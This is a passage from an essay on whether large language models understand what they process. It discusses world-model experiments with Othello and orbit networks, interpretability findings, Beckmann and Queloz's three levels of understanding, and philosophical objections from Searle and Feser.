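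Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello. They took networks that predicted legal moves and trained them further to produce the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes, but the mistakes frequently left the list of legal moves unchanged. This suggests that such networks keep track of as much of the board as they need to predict the next move, and may be unreliable about the rest. It doesn't refute Li and colleagues, who showed that changing their network's internal representation of the board changed its predictions.

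Large language models also gave mostly poor answers in a small test on gravity, although their training text contains Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with an "outcome" attached to 10 of them, and asked each model to fill in the other outcomes. The outcomes were forces, but the instructions didn't mention this. Someone who suspected gravity could have multiplied each known outcome by the square of the planet's distance from the sun, and would have got almost exactly the same number each time. The test covered only five solar systems and three models, so it is weak evidence about models of 2026, but the results resemble the failures that Mancoridis and colleagues found, because these models can certainly state the law.

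The way the coordinates were encoded explains the orbit network's failure more specifically. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 small intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, which started with a random vector. The network therefore had to learn which intervals were next to each other, as if someone had to learn from examples that 51 comes just after 50. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the trained network and found that it had learned this only roughly. Because it couldn't measure distances accurately, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on the square of the distance.

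Liu and colleagues gave a similar network ordinary numbers as coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. This network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they limited it to the planet's last few positions, it could no longer fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit. It instead developed an internal representation of the force, as Newton's theory requires.

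So the original failure doesn't show that networks of this kind can't find such laws. Three networks learned to predict where a planet would go next, but one relied on a patchwork of rules of thumb, another on ellipses and the third on forces, so the training task alone tells us little about how a network makes its predictions. Knowing how the networks are built was still useful. Liu and colleagues changed how far back the network could look because Newton's law needs only the immediate past, and the change had the intended effect.

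### Beckmann and Queloz's three levels

The evidence so far seems mixed. Claude can identify a spider that nobody has mentioned, but GPT-4o can't keep to a rhyme scheme it has just explained. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz propose a way to make sense of both. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they look for three levels of such understanding inside a model.

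The lowest level is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the bridge is mentioned in English or another language or shown in a picture. The feature reaches its highest values only for that bridge. To test the feature's effect, researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude replied that it *was* the Golden Gate Bridge.

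At the next level, which Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. For example, it has an internal link between its representation of Michael Jordan and its representation of his occupation, beyond assigning a high probability to "basketball player" after "Michael Jordan is a". The Othello network's representation of the board is another example, since the network has to update it after every move.

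The highest level is principled understanding, in which a model replaces many memorised facts with a compact rule that connects them. A researcher came across a case after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday. For a long time the network had seemed only to memorise its examples, but then it suddenly began to do well on examples it had never seen. This change, known as "grokking", usually makes a network simpler inside, as one would expect if a rule had replaced a long list of facts. On this account, Liu and colleagues' third network had some principled understanding of orbits, while Vafa and colleagues' network had very little.

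Beckmann and Queloz think a language model can work at the higher levels, but may also repeat fragments of its training text or rely on crude rules of thumb, and may use several of these methods on the same question. They therefore think we should ask which mechanism produced a particular answer, and that it is a mistake to ask whether language models as a class understand. For example, GPT-4o could have explained the rhyme scheme by one mechanism and completed the poem by another.

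This seems sensible, but it makes signs of understanding less useful. A good explanation is a reason to trust a doctor because people who can explain something well can usually do it well too. If a model can explain something by one mechanism and act on it by another, users can infer much less from a good explanation about what the model will do next. They would have to know which mechanism it was using, and at present even its makers usually don't know.

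### Is the board just more form?

A follower of Searle can accept all these experiments and still deny that any language model understands anything. The board inside the Othello network is a pattern of numbers, which on this view are only more symbols with no meaning of their own. The man in Searle's room could do all the network's calculations without knowing there was a game.

Beckmann and Queloz discuss a similar objection, that any network that learns to predict a complicated process will develop internal values that rise and fall with parts of that process. If a value rises when a text mentions a bridge, that doesn't show that the value is *about* the bridge. They reply that the value must also help to produce the model's behaviour, which researchers test by changing the value. This rules out values that merely happen to match, but it can't satisfy Searle, who thinks the wheels of an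 adding machine mean nothing to the machine even though they help to produce its behaviour.

They have a better reply, taken from Mollo and Millière, who apply a theory like Dretske's and Millikan's to language models. Mollo and Millière argue that training gives some internal states the function of representing things, so that a model can misapply them. The reply depends on a theory of that kind being right. Researchers can find out by experiment what a state does and how training produced it, but not whether that is enough for the state to mean something.

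The sceptic's answer is more convincing for spiders and hamburgers than for Othello. Suppose the lists of moves had recorded lamps switching on and off, according to rules with the same structure as Othello's. Training would have produced exactly the same network, so nothing inside it makes it about discs rather than lamps. But two people who played by those rules with lamps would still be playing Othello. If the game is nothing more than its structure, a network that has the structure isn't missing much, whereas there is more to spiders and hamburgers than structure.

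The experiments do count against the common argument that language models can contain only statistics about which words go together, because engineers built them to predict text. This claim about what training produces is false as a general description of language models. It may still be true of much of what they do, and the studies by Mancoridis and Vafa suggest that we can't tell when from a correct answer alone. Vannacci's argument also becomes weaker if "token prediction" is meant as the mechanism that explains a model's answers, since networks with the same task can work in very different ways.

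None of this affects Feser's argument, because he thinks that no computation has any meaning of its own, however it is organised. He could accept the spider, the rhymes and the board as details of how the trick works. But then his argument doesn't depend on the engineers' knowledge of their machines, which gave the comparison with stage magic much of its appeal. He would need to know only that a language model is a computer, which he could have known without learning anything about how it was trained.
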